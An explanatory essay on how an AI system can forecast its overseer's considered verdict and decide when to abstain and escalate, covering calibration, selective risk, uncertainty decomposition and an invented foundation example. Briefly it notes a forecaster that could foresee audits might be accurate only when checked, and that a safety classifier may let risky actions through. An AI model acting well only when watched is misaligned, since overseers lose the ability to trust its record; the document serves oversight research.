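# Calibration, abstention and escalation when an AI forecasts its overseer's considered verdict

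## What the forecaster predicts and when it should decline

An AI system that acts on behalf of other people can choose its actions by forecasting what those people would decide if they thought the matter through. The *overseer* is the person or panel whose judgment the system should follow. The *considered verdict* is what the overseer decides after a specified process of deliberation, and the *forecaster* is the model that predicts it. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, so the system also needs a rule for declining. When a forecast looks doubtful or the case looks new, the system holds off and sends the case to the overseer for actual deliberation. Two bodies of work are relevant to this rule, the statistics of classifiers that may refuse to answer and AI safety research on how a few hours of human judgment could govern a very large number of machine decisions.

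In an invented example, a charitable foundation uses an AI assistant that makes 10,000 decisions a month, such as whether to pay an invoice early, extend a reporting deadline or let a grantee move money between budget lines. The overseer is a three-person panel that can deliberate on 100 cases a month, and the foundation has 500 of the panel's past verdicts on file. If each deliberation takes an hour and a half, 100 of them take 150 hours, about a working month. The foundation would need 100 such panels to deliberate on every decision.

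### Quick reactions and considered verdicts

A person can answer a question one way after half a minute and the opposite way after an afternoon with the documents. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) distinguished fast judgments, which take roughly 30 seconds or less, from slow ones, which may involve long reasoning, research, experiments and discussion with others. A jury's verdict and a doctor's advice after a thorough examination are both slow judgments.

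*Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides by Evans for the same project, describes a hypothetical judge, Alice, assessing Mitt Romney's claim that he cut the size of the Massachusetts government as governor. After 20 seconds she gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. After a minute she says 40%, after 320 seconds 20%, after 540 seconds 25%, and after long research 0%. A forecaster trained to reproduce her 20-second answer would not have learnt to predict her final one.

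Suppose a grantee asks the foundation to move $4,000 from travel to salaries. A panel member who hears the request in passing says yes because the sum is small. The assistant should forecast what the panel decides after an hour with the file, when it notices that the new salary goes to the director's brother and refuses the request.

How often the two kinds of judgment differ depends on the task, and there is little data. In the pilot that Evans describes, participants judged political statements under time limits that increased in steps from 20 seconds to nine minutes. At the three extensions of time, 12%, 11% and 5% of answers crossed from one side of 50% to the other, and accuracy rose from 56% at the quickest stage to 65% at the slowest. Hours of work might well overturn more first reactions than nine minutes did. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*,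 asked eight people to rate a language model's answers soon after a conversation and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. In the 71 follow-ups, most revisions of trust were downward. The sample is very small, and participants had often checked the answer against outside sources in the meantime, so the study mixes the effects of further thought and new information. A foundation that specifies its panel's deliberation must also decide which documents the panel sees and whether it may wait for consequences.

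Everyday approvals can be inattentive as well as quick. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, originally asked users to approve each command or file change, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To address this, Anthropic added a mode in which a classifier replaces the user's approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier matched or outperformed human approval in internal attacks, outside penetration tests and real sessions. This is Anthropic's own account, and it compares the classifier with developers who are clicking through prompts. A system could outperform them and still do much worse than the same developers would if they read each command carefully.

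Considered verdicts are expensive. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from the research organisation Ought, estimates that one slow judgment could take five hours. Slides from the same project, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), guess that a single label takes two hours of expertise and costs perhaps $100. At $100 each, the foundation's 500 verdicts on file cost it $50,000, and full deliberation on a month's cases would cost $1 million. A forecaster can produce 10,000 predictions for a tiny fraction of that. Evans and his colleagues also hoped to spend less on training data by collecting many fast judgments and only a few slow ones. The forecaster would still predict the slow judgments, using the fast ones as evidence.

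### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the idea of acting on forecast verdicts an unusually clean form in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on a website that hosted writing about AI safety. He starts from three familiar kinds of supervision. A system may run with no human involved, it may do only what a human tells it, or it may act while a human watches and can override it. His fourth kind works like this:

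1. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a very small probability. His figure is 0.001%.
2. On heads, the system consults a human, supplies the context and collects the human's answer, which may arrive long after the decision.
3. On heads and tails alike, the system predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on the prediction as if the human had said it.

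The coin gives the forecaster a definite experiment to predict. The question becomes "What will the panel answer, given that the coin has come up heads?" rather than the vague "What would the panel think?", and people can check the forecast whenever the coin comes up heads. The forecaster must not be able to foresee the coin, or it could choose to be accurate only when its forecast will be checked. Christiano would keep the probability of heads above zero so that the human stays in practice and the forecaster gets training data.

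Because the human answers so rarely, they can spend as long as they need on each answer, and the "human" can even be a large group. Christiano mentions a whole democracy as an extreme case. He also argues that the forecast may be better than the decision of a real human in the loop who is hurried or under emotional pressure, since it aims to predict what that person would say after careful thought.

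At the foundation, a coin with a 0.001% chance of heads would come up heads about once in ten months. The panel can hear cases at a thousand times that rate. More importantly, the system in Christiano's scheme acts on its prediction even when the coin lands heads, so the consultation trains the forecaster but does not stop the action. A panel that hears a doubtful case before the assistant acts can stop the action. The coin also picks cases regardless of doubt, which makes it suitable for measuring errors that nobody suspected, while a rule for declining selects the cases most likely to be wrong.

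Christiano claims that with a strong predictor, every failure of the system comes either from a failure of the predictor or from a mistake that would also have occurred under human oversight. This is close to true by definition, because if the forecast is right, the system does what the overseer would have ordered, and any resulting harm would have happened anyway. For weak predictors, he claims only that differences between the system's preferences and the overseer's will not cause failures, though the system may make errors that a human overseer would have caught.

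Yudkowsky (2015), another writer on AI alignment, accepted a version of this claim only with conditions. One concerns what the overseer remembers, since a human who was really in the loop would have seen the previous 99 questions and might answer the hundredth differently as a result. The foundation could run into this problem with deadline extensions. A panel would grant a single request for two more weeks, but not if it had watched the same grantee ask nine times before. A forecaster that correctly predicts the verdict on each request in isolation would therefore grant all ten without making a wrong forecast. The foundation can solve much of this problem by showing the panel the grantee's history whenever it deliberates, and by having the assistant forecast that better-informed verdict.

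Yudkowsky's larger doubt was about accuracy, because he did not expect many of the systems people would want to build to predict their operators reliably at the most critical moments. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into but an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the AI again predicts that the human will say "red". That prediction is reasonable given the data, but the human can easily see that it is wrong. He therefore took Christiano's "good enough" prediction to mean an accurate one, which is a harder standard than being reasonable given past cases. The two men were not far apart on the logic of the claim, and by Yudkowsky's account they differed mainly in how well they expected such systems to predict people.

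Calibration, abstention and escalation address mistaken forecasts, but they do not help when the panel would deliberate at length and still choose badly.

### Declining to act on a forecast

Christiano described the same danger in the project summary for the grant that supported his early work on the idea, which Kumar (2016) reproduces in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*. According to the summary, safety requires that AI systems do no harm by incorrectly predicting the human operator. The profile also includes an example of how a system could handle this danger. A phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert, which is unlike anything it has done before. Because the phone has no good basis for judging whether the alert was welcome, it sends a record to an evaluator, who asks the owner and reports back. The alert has already disrupted the call by then, so the review helps only with later calls.

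Ought's stated general aim was for its forecasters to stay well calibrated under distribution shift, when the cases they see in use differ from those used to build the system. A system cannot always find the best action in a novel situation, but it should recognise the novelty and act conservatively, for instance by asking a human for guidance or taking an action known to be safe in all situations.

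The project made little progress towards that goal. Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on political statements and rough numerical estimates, but reported that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground because fast and slow judgments were too similar and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. Their best algorithm reached a mean squared error of 0.123 on the political statements, against 0.137 for always guessing 50%, and 0.098 against 0.138 on the estimates. The models were small by present standards, so the results are weak evidence of what a current language model could do. The researchers also drew the test questions at random from the same pool as the training questions, so they did not measure performance under distribution shift.

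As Ought explained to volunteers, a judge is *calibrated* if things they call 90% likely happen roughly 90% of the time. The assistant is calibrated if the panel would agree with a fraction p of the forecasts to which it gives a confidence score of p. Calibration alone doesn't show the panel which forecasts are likely to be wrong. A forecaster that is right 99% of the time and reports 99% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its wrong forecasts the same score as its right ones.

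The rule for declining has an older history. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the cost of an error and the cost of a rejection. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) gives the modern definitions. A forecaster f predicts the verdict Y on a case X, and a selection function s returns 1 if the system acts on the forecast and 0 if it does not. Then:

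- *coverage* = P(s(X) = 1), the share of cases in which the system acts on the forecast;
- *selective risk* = P(f(X) ≠ Y | s(X) = 1), the error rate among those cases.

The assistant *abstains* when it sets s(X) to 0 and *escalates* when it sends the case on for actual deliberation. It can abstain without escalating, for example by leaving a payment on hold. Ought's "action known to be safe" is another example. A stricter s reduces coverage but usually lowers selective risk.

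Suppose the foundation's forecaster is right in 9,900 of the month's 10,000 decisions, and the assistant flags 100 cases, all of which go to the panel. One possible month looks like this:

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Not flagged** (the assistant acts) | 9,860 | 40 |
| **Flagged** (the panel deliberates) | 40 | 60 |

Coverage is 99%. The panel corrects 60 errors and confirms 40 forecasts that were already right. The 40 wrong forecasts in the upper row are *unflagged errors*, because no check on confidence or novelty marked them, and the assistant acted on every one. Selective risk is 40 out of 9,900, or about 0.4%.

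If the forecaster's accuracy and the panel's workload stayed the same but only 5 of the 100 flagged forecasts were wrong, 95 errors would go unflagged. Selective risk would rise to about 0.96%, barely better than the 1% the foundation would expect from flagging cases at random. The two months have the same accuracy and coverage, and differ only in how many of the errors were flagged.

A good flag also cannot make up for a poor forecaster when the panel can deliberate only 100 times a month. If the forecaster were right only 95% of the time, it would make 500 errors a month. Even if every deliberation corrected one, 400 would remain.

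Claude Code's classifier makes mistakes that correspond to two of these cells. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that it may let some risky actions through and may block some harmless ones. If Claude keeps attempting blocked actions, the software eventually asks the user. A user who runs into a mistaken block may notice the mistake, but gets no prompt when the classifier lets a risky action through.

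The foundation has the same problem with its own table. At the end of the month it can fill in the lower row, because the panel has given a verdict on each of those cases. It knows only the total for the upper row, 9,900, unless the panel also deliberates on a random sample of unflagged cases. A wrong forecast like the one for the tenth barrel would be in that row with a high confidence score, and nothing in the month's records would distinguish it from the 9,860 correct ones.

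## Choosing the verdict to calibrate against when overseers disagree

The foundation's monthly table marks every forecast right or wrong, which assumes that each case has one verdict, but the members of a three-person panel may disagree. Suppose two members would let a grantee file its report two months late and the third would refuse. The assistant could forecast the vote of one member, such as the chair. It could also forecast the majority's decision, or the split, expressed as the probability that a panel member approves. A forecast can be right against one of these targets and wrong against another, so the foundation has to choose a target before it can measure calibration.

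### One member, the majority or the whole split

A forecaster that predicts one person's verdict has a single target even when overseers disagree, but it may do badly whenever that person dissents. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, asked ten language models how an unnamed US Supreme Court justice had answered the central yes-or-no question of a case. Each of the 110 test cases had one opinion of the Court and one dissent. With no information about the justice, the models gave the Court's answer 91% of the time and were right on exactly half of the opinions. With a profile of the justice's legal philosophy, compiled from earlier opinions, average accuracy rose to 61.7%, and the best model reached 71.2%. But the average was 83% for justices who wrote for the Court and only 41% for dissenters, whom the models still usually placed on the Court's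 side. If the foundation took the chair's verdict as its target, it should expect errors to be concentrated in the cases where the chair disagrees with the other two.

The usual alternative is to measure calibration against the majority's verdict. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this measure fails when people really disagree. Suppose that, for each request in a set, two-thirds of the people who might sit on the panel would approve and one-third would refuse. A forecaster that has learnt this exactly reports a 67% chance of approval. But the majority of those people would approve every request, so the forecaster would have to report 100% to count as calibrated.

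- If the foundation checks against one member drawn at random, 67% is correct.
- If it checks against the majority of three members drawn at random, who vote independently, approval wins with probability (2/3)³ + 3(2/3)²(1/3) = 20/27, or about 74%.
- If it checks against the majority of everyone who might sit, approval wins every time, and the forecaster looks underconfident by 33 percentage points.

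Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scored an "oracle" that reported the annotators' split on each item. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy against the majority label, was 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model that they trained for the task, had a lower error of 0.14, even though it got the majority label wrong on a quarter of the items. A standard correction that rescales all of a model's probabilities cut RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03, but its average distance from the annotators' distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. They recommend measuring that distance for each item, as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares.

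Their objection has less force against a fixed panel with a voting rule. If the same three people always sit and two votes carry a motion, "Will the panel approve?" has a definite answer, and a forecaster can be calibrated on it. But it would have to report nearly 100% for a stable 2–1 split in favor, just as it would for a unanimous approval. The foundation would do better to have the assistant forecast the three votes, because that forecast gives the chance of a majority and also shows how the panel is likely to split.

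The spread of the forecaster's own answers can understate how much overseers will disagree, so it can't replace a forecast of the split. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested language models on underspecified questions and found that they tended to pick one interpretation and answer with apparent confidence. Repeated answers then agree, and an uncertainty score based on their spread stays low even though people would read the question in several ways.

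### Two reasons for an even forecast

A forecast of the split can still be 50% for different reasons. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, so that doctors would disagree about it, or it may be clear to any doctor while the model cannot tell which of two diagnoses applies. Uncertainty from real disagreement or noise among the overseers is called *aleatoric*, and a better forecaster could not remove it. More verdicts would reduce *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the forecaster's ignorance.

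Entropy gives a standard way to split the two. Let θ be the share of panel votes that would go to approval on a given request. The uncertainty about one vote, when θ is known, is

H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ),

which is 1 bit when the panel divides evenly and 0 when it is unanimous. The forecaster doesn't know θ. It has a belief about θ, and its forecast is the average of θ under that belief, E[θ]. The total uncertainty about the next vote is therefore H(E[θ]). If someone revealed θ, the uncertainty left over would be H(θ), which the forecaster expects to be E[H(θ)]. That remainder is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is what the revelation would remove:

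H(E[θ]) = E[H(θ)] + { H(E[θ]) − E[H(θ)] }.

The term in braces is never negative, because the entropy curve bends downwards. It also equals the *mutual information* between θ and the next vote, which is how much one more vote is expected to reveal about θ.

Three requests can have the same forecast of 50% and the same total of 1 bit:

| What the forecaster has to go on | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
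|---|---|---|
| 100 votes on equivalent requests, 50 for and 50 against | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| No votes, with every value of θ equally likely | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Certainty that the panel is unanimous, but not which way | 0 | 1 |

A flag that uses total entropy would treat all three rows alike. The decomposition separates them, but in the middle row it attributes most of the uncertainty to disagreement, even though nobody has asked the panel anything. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) make this one of their main objections in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They would expect a measure of ignorance to be highest when the forecaster has no data, and they conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses instead. This matters less for escalation than it might seem, because the foundation wants to know how much it would learn from another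 vote, and in the bottom row a single vote would settle everything. But the 0.72 in the middle row is an average over possible panels, and a foundation that read it as a finding would conclude, before anyone had voted, that its own panel was divided.

Estimates from real models are even less reliable. Wimmer and colleagues varied the amount of training data in four experiments. In three of them, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as data were added, although the true noise had not changed. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing epistemic estimators become almost random once the data contain a non-trivial amount of real aleatoric uncertainty. For the foundation, that uncertainty arises in the cases where the panel divides. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion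 Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of software that reads facial expressions, sensibly concludes that theory cannot validate a split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It checks the aleatoric part against disagreement among human annotators and the epistemic part against a known change in the data.

### Recording separate votes

The foundation can make the two kinds of uncertainty much easier to tell apart by keeping two independent labels for each scan. Ahdritz and colleagues show that a forecaster cannot distinguish them from one label per case if it never sees the same case twice. Over many scans with a 50% forecast, half the labels are "cast" whether every scan is ambiguous or half are clear positives and half clear negatives. With two labels per scan, the pairs conflict half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

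Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. They train a model to predict two people's answers to the same question and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If the model already has the right distribution, the peek is no help. Their measure of ignorance about an answer y is

V(y) = p(y) × [p(y again, having seen y) − p(y)].

When the panel is split 50–50, seeing one approval leaves the chance of another at 50%, and V is 0. When the panel is unanimous but we don't know which way, seeing one approval raises the chance of another to 100%, and V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

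A file with 500 outcomes therefore holds much less information than one with the 1,500 votes behind them. The votes have to be independent, so panel members would need to study the documents separately and write down their verdicts before they talk. Votes taken after a discussion may hide the original split. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants from different model families discussed questions they had disagreed on and always reached agreement, largely because the more flexible model adopted the other's answer. A judge model then accepted the consensus at least 99.5% of the time, and the consensus was sometimes wrong. People may change their answers less readily than language models, but a forceful chair could easily produce the same unanimity in a panel.

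Three votes are also a small sample. If the pool of possible members is evenly divided, three independent votes will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that a handful of annotators per item is enough to match the general shape of human disagreement, but ranking items by how uncertain people are about them takes many. The foundation can learn from its file that reporting extensions tend to divide the panel, but not much about whether a particular extension would.

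### Lail's test of escalating on ignorance

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, applied the decomposition to the question of which cases should go to human experts. The setting is an LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of people. The judge predicts the distribution of labels, q, that a pool of experts would give to an item. A trust weight, λ, sets how many real labels that prediction is worth. The belief about the pool is then a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities, with counts

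α = λq + c,

where c is the tally of real labels already in hand. If the foundation's assistant forecasts 80% approval and has a trust of 5, the forecast counts as four approvals and one refusal. One real approval and two real refusals bring the counts to five and three, and the forecast drops to 62.5%.

A regression sets λ for each item from features such as its similarity to labelled items, the judge's stated confidence and how much the judge's answers vary when the prompt is reworded. It learns from ordinary labels by finding the trust weights that make those labels most probable. Short formulas then give the aleatoric and epistemic parts and the value of one more label, without further calls to the judge. Under squared error, that value is G/(α₀ + 1)², where α₀ is the total of the counts and G is 0.5 for an even forecast. For the request with 100 split votes in the table above, α₀ is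 102, and for the request with no votes it is 2, so one more vote is worth about 1,200 times as much on the second request.

Lail first tried the method on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, read a description of each die that was uninformative, weak, directional or strong, and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. The fitted epistemic score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error of the estimate and 0.08 with the true randomness of the die. For the aleatoric score, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.45, so the method did separate the two kinds of uncertainty in this test. But the regression also used the quality of each description as a feature, and a foundation has no such clear measure of how much its assistant knows.

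The judge's stated confidence did not track its accuracy. With uninformative descriptions, its confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100, while its mean error was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 2. With a weak hint, the error was almost the same, at 0.54, but confidence fell to 0.4. Strong descriptions cut the error to 0.007, yet confidence was only 14.8. Perhaps a judge with no information was confident that an even split was the best available guess, which would be reasonable but is not what it was asked. The result should not count against the model's probabilities in general. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) tested 16 models on simulated cases with exactly known probabilities. After 25 labelled examples, GPT-5.6 Terra gave the most accurate probabilities in the peer-review task.

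Lail's second experiment used human disagreement, on 3,113 ChaosNLI items with 100 annotators each. Half of each item's labels were available for fitting and for purchase, and the other half served to score the results. Each rule chose a tenth of the items, 311, to send for expert labels. The table gives the total error that those labels removed, measured as distance from the annotators' distribution:

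| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic part (mutual information) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest value of one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by the epistemic part removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than choosing at random. This is a reason to be wary of escalating on total uncertainty. The evidence for the epistemic score is much weaker. In Lail's planned test, the advantage of ranking by the value of one more label over ranking by entropy was inconclusive (4.5, 95% interval −2.2 to 9.4). The comparison that gave 15.0 was exploratory, and picking the items with the fewest labels did about as well.

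The tie arose because the fitted trust was nearly the same for every item, at about five labels, so items' evidence differed only with the number of labels they had, which Lail deliberately varied from 0 to 10. At the foundation, almost every new request arrives with no votes of its own. If trust were also uniform there, all requests would have equal evidence, and Lail's ranking would nearly coincide with the entropy ranking it is meant to replace. Any gain would have to come from trust that varies with how familiar the request is, which the real data did not test. Lail acknowledges this gap and says no public dataset could fill it. An independent replication would be valuable because both experiments used one judge model and the sole author works for a company, Composo AI.

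### Whether contested cases should go to the panel

Lail advises escalating the items that the judge is ignorant about rather than those on which experts really disagree. This follows from the goal of the experiments, which was to estimate the pool's distribution, so a correct forecast of a 50–50 split counts as no error. But the foundation's assistant has to do something with the request, and whichever way it acts on an even split, it will go against the panel's actual decision about half the time.

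Suppose 100 travel requests arrive in a month, and the panel's decisions on such requests divide evenly for reasons that no forecaster can detect. Another 100 requests are for equipment loans, which the panel has never considered, and the forecast for those is also 50%. The panel can hear only one group, and either choice corrects about 50 wrong forecasts this month. Hearing the loans also teaches the forecaster how the panel treats loans, while hearing the travel requests leaves it with another 50 errors next month. On these numbers Lail is right. But if the forecaster is calibrated and 90% sure about the loans, hearing them corrects only 10 errors. An assistant that escalated only ignorance would then act on the travel requests and make 50 unflagged errors, even though it had measured the panel's disagreement on them perfectly. How to divide the panel's hours between correcting errors and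 learning is a separate problem, but a flag that ignores disputes omits information needed to solve it.

Some of the disagreement may also disappear on careful review. Lail's model includes an annotator's own noise, the gap between the label given and the score the annotator would reach with unlimited care, and counts it as aleatoric. Another label of the same quality would not remove this noise, but an hour with the file might, and the considered verdict is by definition what the panel decides after that hour. In the case of the director's brother, two members might approve the $4,000 transfer and one might object, but all three would refuse it once they had read the papers. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes to divide uncertainty into what new data would reduce and what it would not. On that view, whether the noise is reducible depends on which data the foundation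 can get. If the votes on file are quick ones, a split among them may be a good reason to deliberate. ChaosNLI doesn't show whether deliberation would resolve such splits, because its annotators worked independently.

Other disagreements would remain however much the overseers read. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven people compared pairs of chatbot answers in 21 cases chosen because language models disagreed on them. The raters agreed 92.8% of the time on specific qualities, such as which answer was more detailed, but only 57.6% of the time on which answer was better. They seem to have noticed the same qualities but weighed them differently. The sample is tiny, and the language models in the same study agreed much less often on factual accuracy than on most other qualities, so not every dispute is about priorities. When a dispute is about priorities, the forecaster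 would learn little from more verdicts on individual cases, but a general ruling could settle hundreds of cases at once. For example, the panel might decide that a late report matters less than an interrupted project.

A panel may also want to hear some cases because its members disagree about them. The justices in the Supreme Court study divided on every test case, and few litigants would give up a hearing for a forecast just because the split was already known. This is a strong reason to refer a decision to end a grant, but a weak reason to refer a two-week extension, since the panel would probably rather set a rule for extensions than keep hearing individual requests.

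So the advice holds for building a better forecaster, but it is unsafe as the only rule for deciding which actions need a human. The foundation could find out how far to depart from it with a fairly small test. The panel would deliberate on 30 requests on which the members' separate first votes had split, then vote again by secret ballot so that nobody gives way merely to end the meeting. If most of the 30 end in unanimity, a split first vote is a sign of haste, and the assistant should escalate similar cases. If most stay split, the panel can write a rule for the small requests and decide the large ones itself.

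## Measuring how confident the forecaster should be

Once the foundation has settled whose verdict the assistant should forecast, each forecast needs a confidence score. The score should be calibrated. It should also be lower on wrong forecasts than on right ones, because the 100 cases with the lowest scores will go to the panel each month.

### Calibration and ranking in ten forecasts

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) checks the first job. It sorts forecasts into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares the share of right forecasts in each bin, acc(b), with the average score there, conf(b). If bin b holds n_b of the n forecasts, then

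ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate right forecasts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right forecast has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right forecast scores higher than every wrong one.

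The *Brier score* responds to both properties. Let p_i be the confidence score on forecast i, and let y_i be 1 if the forecast is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

Lower is better. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, because reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

Suppose two forecasters predict the same ten verdicts and both get the same eight right. The first gives every forecast 80% confidence, which matches its success rate. The second gives 99% to the eight right forecasts and 95% to the two wrong ones.

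| Forecaster | Score on the 8 right | Score on the 2 wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 95% | 0.182 | 0.181 | 1 |
| Overconfident, after rescaling | 94% | 10% | 0.067 | 0.005 | 1 |

The flat forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has the better Brier score of the first two rows. But if the panel can hear only two of the ten cases, the flat forecaster's identical confidence scores don help it choose which two, and a random pair contains 0.4 errors on average. The overconfident forecaster gives its two lowest confidence scores to the two cases it gets wrong, so the panel would hear those cases and correct both errors.

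The last row uses Platt scaling, which replaces a score p with σ(a × logit(p) + b). Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. Normally a and b are fitted to cases with known verdicts, but the table uses a = 3 and b = −11. When a is positive, rescaling keeps the scores in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays at 1. No such formula improves the flat forecaster, because its ten equal scores remain equal.

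Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this for every strictly increasing rescaling and demonstrate it on real scores. They asked eight small language models how likely it was that given answers were correct. With 16 labelled cases from the task, temperature scaling (the version of the formula with b = 0) cut the average ECE from 0.393 to 0.254 and left AUROC at 0.611. Temperature scaling would not have corrected the overconfident forecaster in the table, because without b a score above 50% can't fall below 50%. Rescaling does change which cases clear a fixed cut-off, so anyone who rescales the scores has to choose the cut-off again. When Afrin and Shihab accepted every score of at least 50%, rescaling with data from other tasks cut coverage from 74% to 37% and increased decision loss.

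### Six ways to get a score

There are several ways to get a confidence score from a language model, which differ in how much computation they use and how much access to the model's internals they require.

| Score | Cost per forecast | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | One run | Token probabilities |
| Stated percentage | One run | Text output only |
| Repeated sampling | About ten runs | Text output only |
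| Ensemble of models | One run per model, sometimes one more to combine them | Several models |
| Simulated individual judges | About five runs with longer prompts | Past verdicts and token probabilities |
| Probe on internal activations | One run, after training | The model's activations and many known verdicts |

A *token* is the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. If the assistant's forecast ends with the token "approve" or "refuse", the probability it gave that token can serve as the score. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many commercial providers withhold these probabilities. Training on human feedback can also distort them. A reasoning model that has just written a page in favor of approval will almost certainly write "approve" next, so the probability of that token probably measures how well the ending fits the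 page rather than how sound the argument is.

Asking for a percentage works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but the answers are often too high and depend on wording. Afrin and Shihab found that the share of unusable replies ranged from 2% to 11% across paraphrases of one prompt. In Lail's dice experiment, stated confidence did not track accuracy. Even a good stated percentage does little if the model also decides when to abstain. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that stated confidence and its calibration stayed stable, but the models did not use that confidence when deciding whether to answer. The foundation should therefore apply its cut-off in ordinary software outside the model.

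With repeated sampling, the assistant forecasts the same case ten times with some randomness, and its confidence score is the share of runs that agree with the most common verdict. A mistake it makes every time therefore scores 100%, and adding runs doesn't fix this. In *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), going from 10 samples to 30 lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, only from 0.140 to 0.137.

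An ensemble uses several models instead of repeated runs of one. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) add a "fuser", another model that takes the others' verdicts and reasons as input and produces the final verdict. They report better calibration than with simple voting. An ensemble still fails when its members make the same mistake, and models trained on similar text may share many mistakes.

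A *probe* is a small statistical model that takes as input a larger model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear regression to the activations at the last token of a judge's output, using the Brier score as the loss, to predict whether the verdict was right. Once trained, the probe takes about a tenth as much computation as sampling ten times. But the user needs access to the activations, which rules out most commercial models, and may have to retrain the probe whenever the model changes. Probes can also be too cautious on easy material. For Llama 8B on RewardBench, a test on which judges are usually right, the probe had an ECE of 0.145, compared with only 0.038 for the judge's stated percentage.

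### Simulated Annotators

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tried another approach, which they call Simulated Annotators. The task was to predict which of two texts most human annotators preferred. Their method works in three steps:

1. Put five examples of one annotator's past choices in the prompt and ask the model how that annotator would judge the new pair.
2. Repeat this for five annotators, recording the probability of each verdict every time.
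3. Average the probabilities. The verdict with the highest average is the forecast, and that average is the confidence score.

For the foundation, the assistant would read a few of the chair's past votes and predict her vote on the new request, then do the same for the other two members. Suppose the probabilities of approval are 95%, 90% and 30%. The average is 72%, which is the expected share of votes in favor. If the members vote independently, the chance that at least two approve is 90%, and a panel with a fixed majority rule should use this figure.

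The researchers compared their score with two cheaper ones on AlpacaEval, a collection of chatbot answers. All the results below are for GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model of that period:

| Score | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | 72.4% | 0.217 | 0.642 |
| Stated percentage | 72.4% | 0.215 | 0.550 |
| Simulated annotators, random labels | 72.0% | 0.113 | 0.705 |
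| Simulated annotators, majority labels | 73.0% | 0.106 | 0.718 |
| Simulated annotators, individual labels | 73.4% | 0.095 | 0.723 |

Calibration error (ECE) fell by more than half, and the ranking of errors (AUROC) improved as well. The row with random labels is an ablation, which removes the real preferences to test how much they contributed. Its prompts held the same example pairs, but the text marked as preferred was picked at random. The random labels still produced 85% of the fall in ECE and 78% of the rise in AUROC, so most of the benefit on AlpacaEval seems to come from averaging over five varied prompts, and rather little from knowing what anyone prefers.

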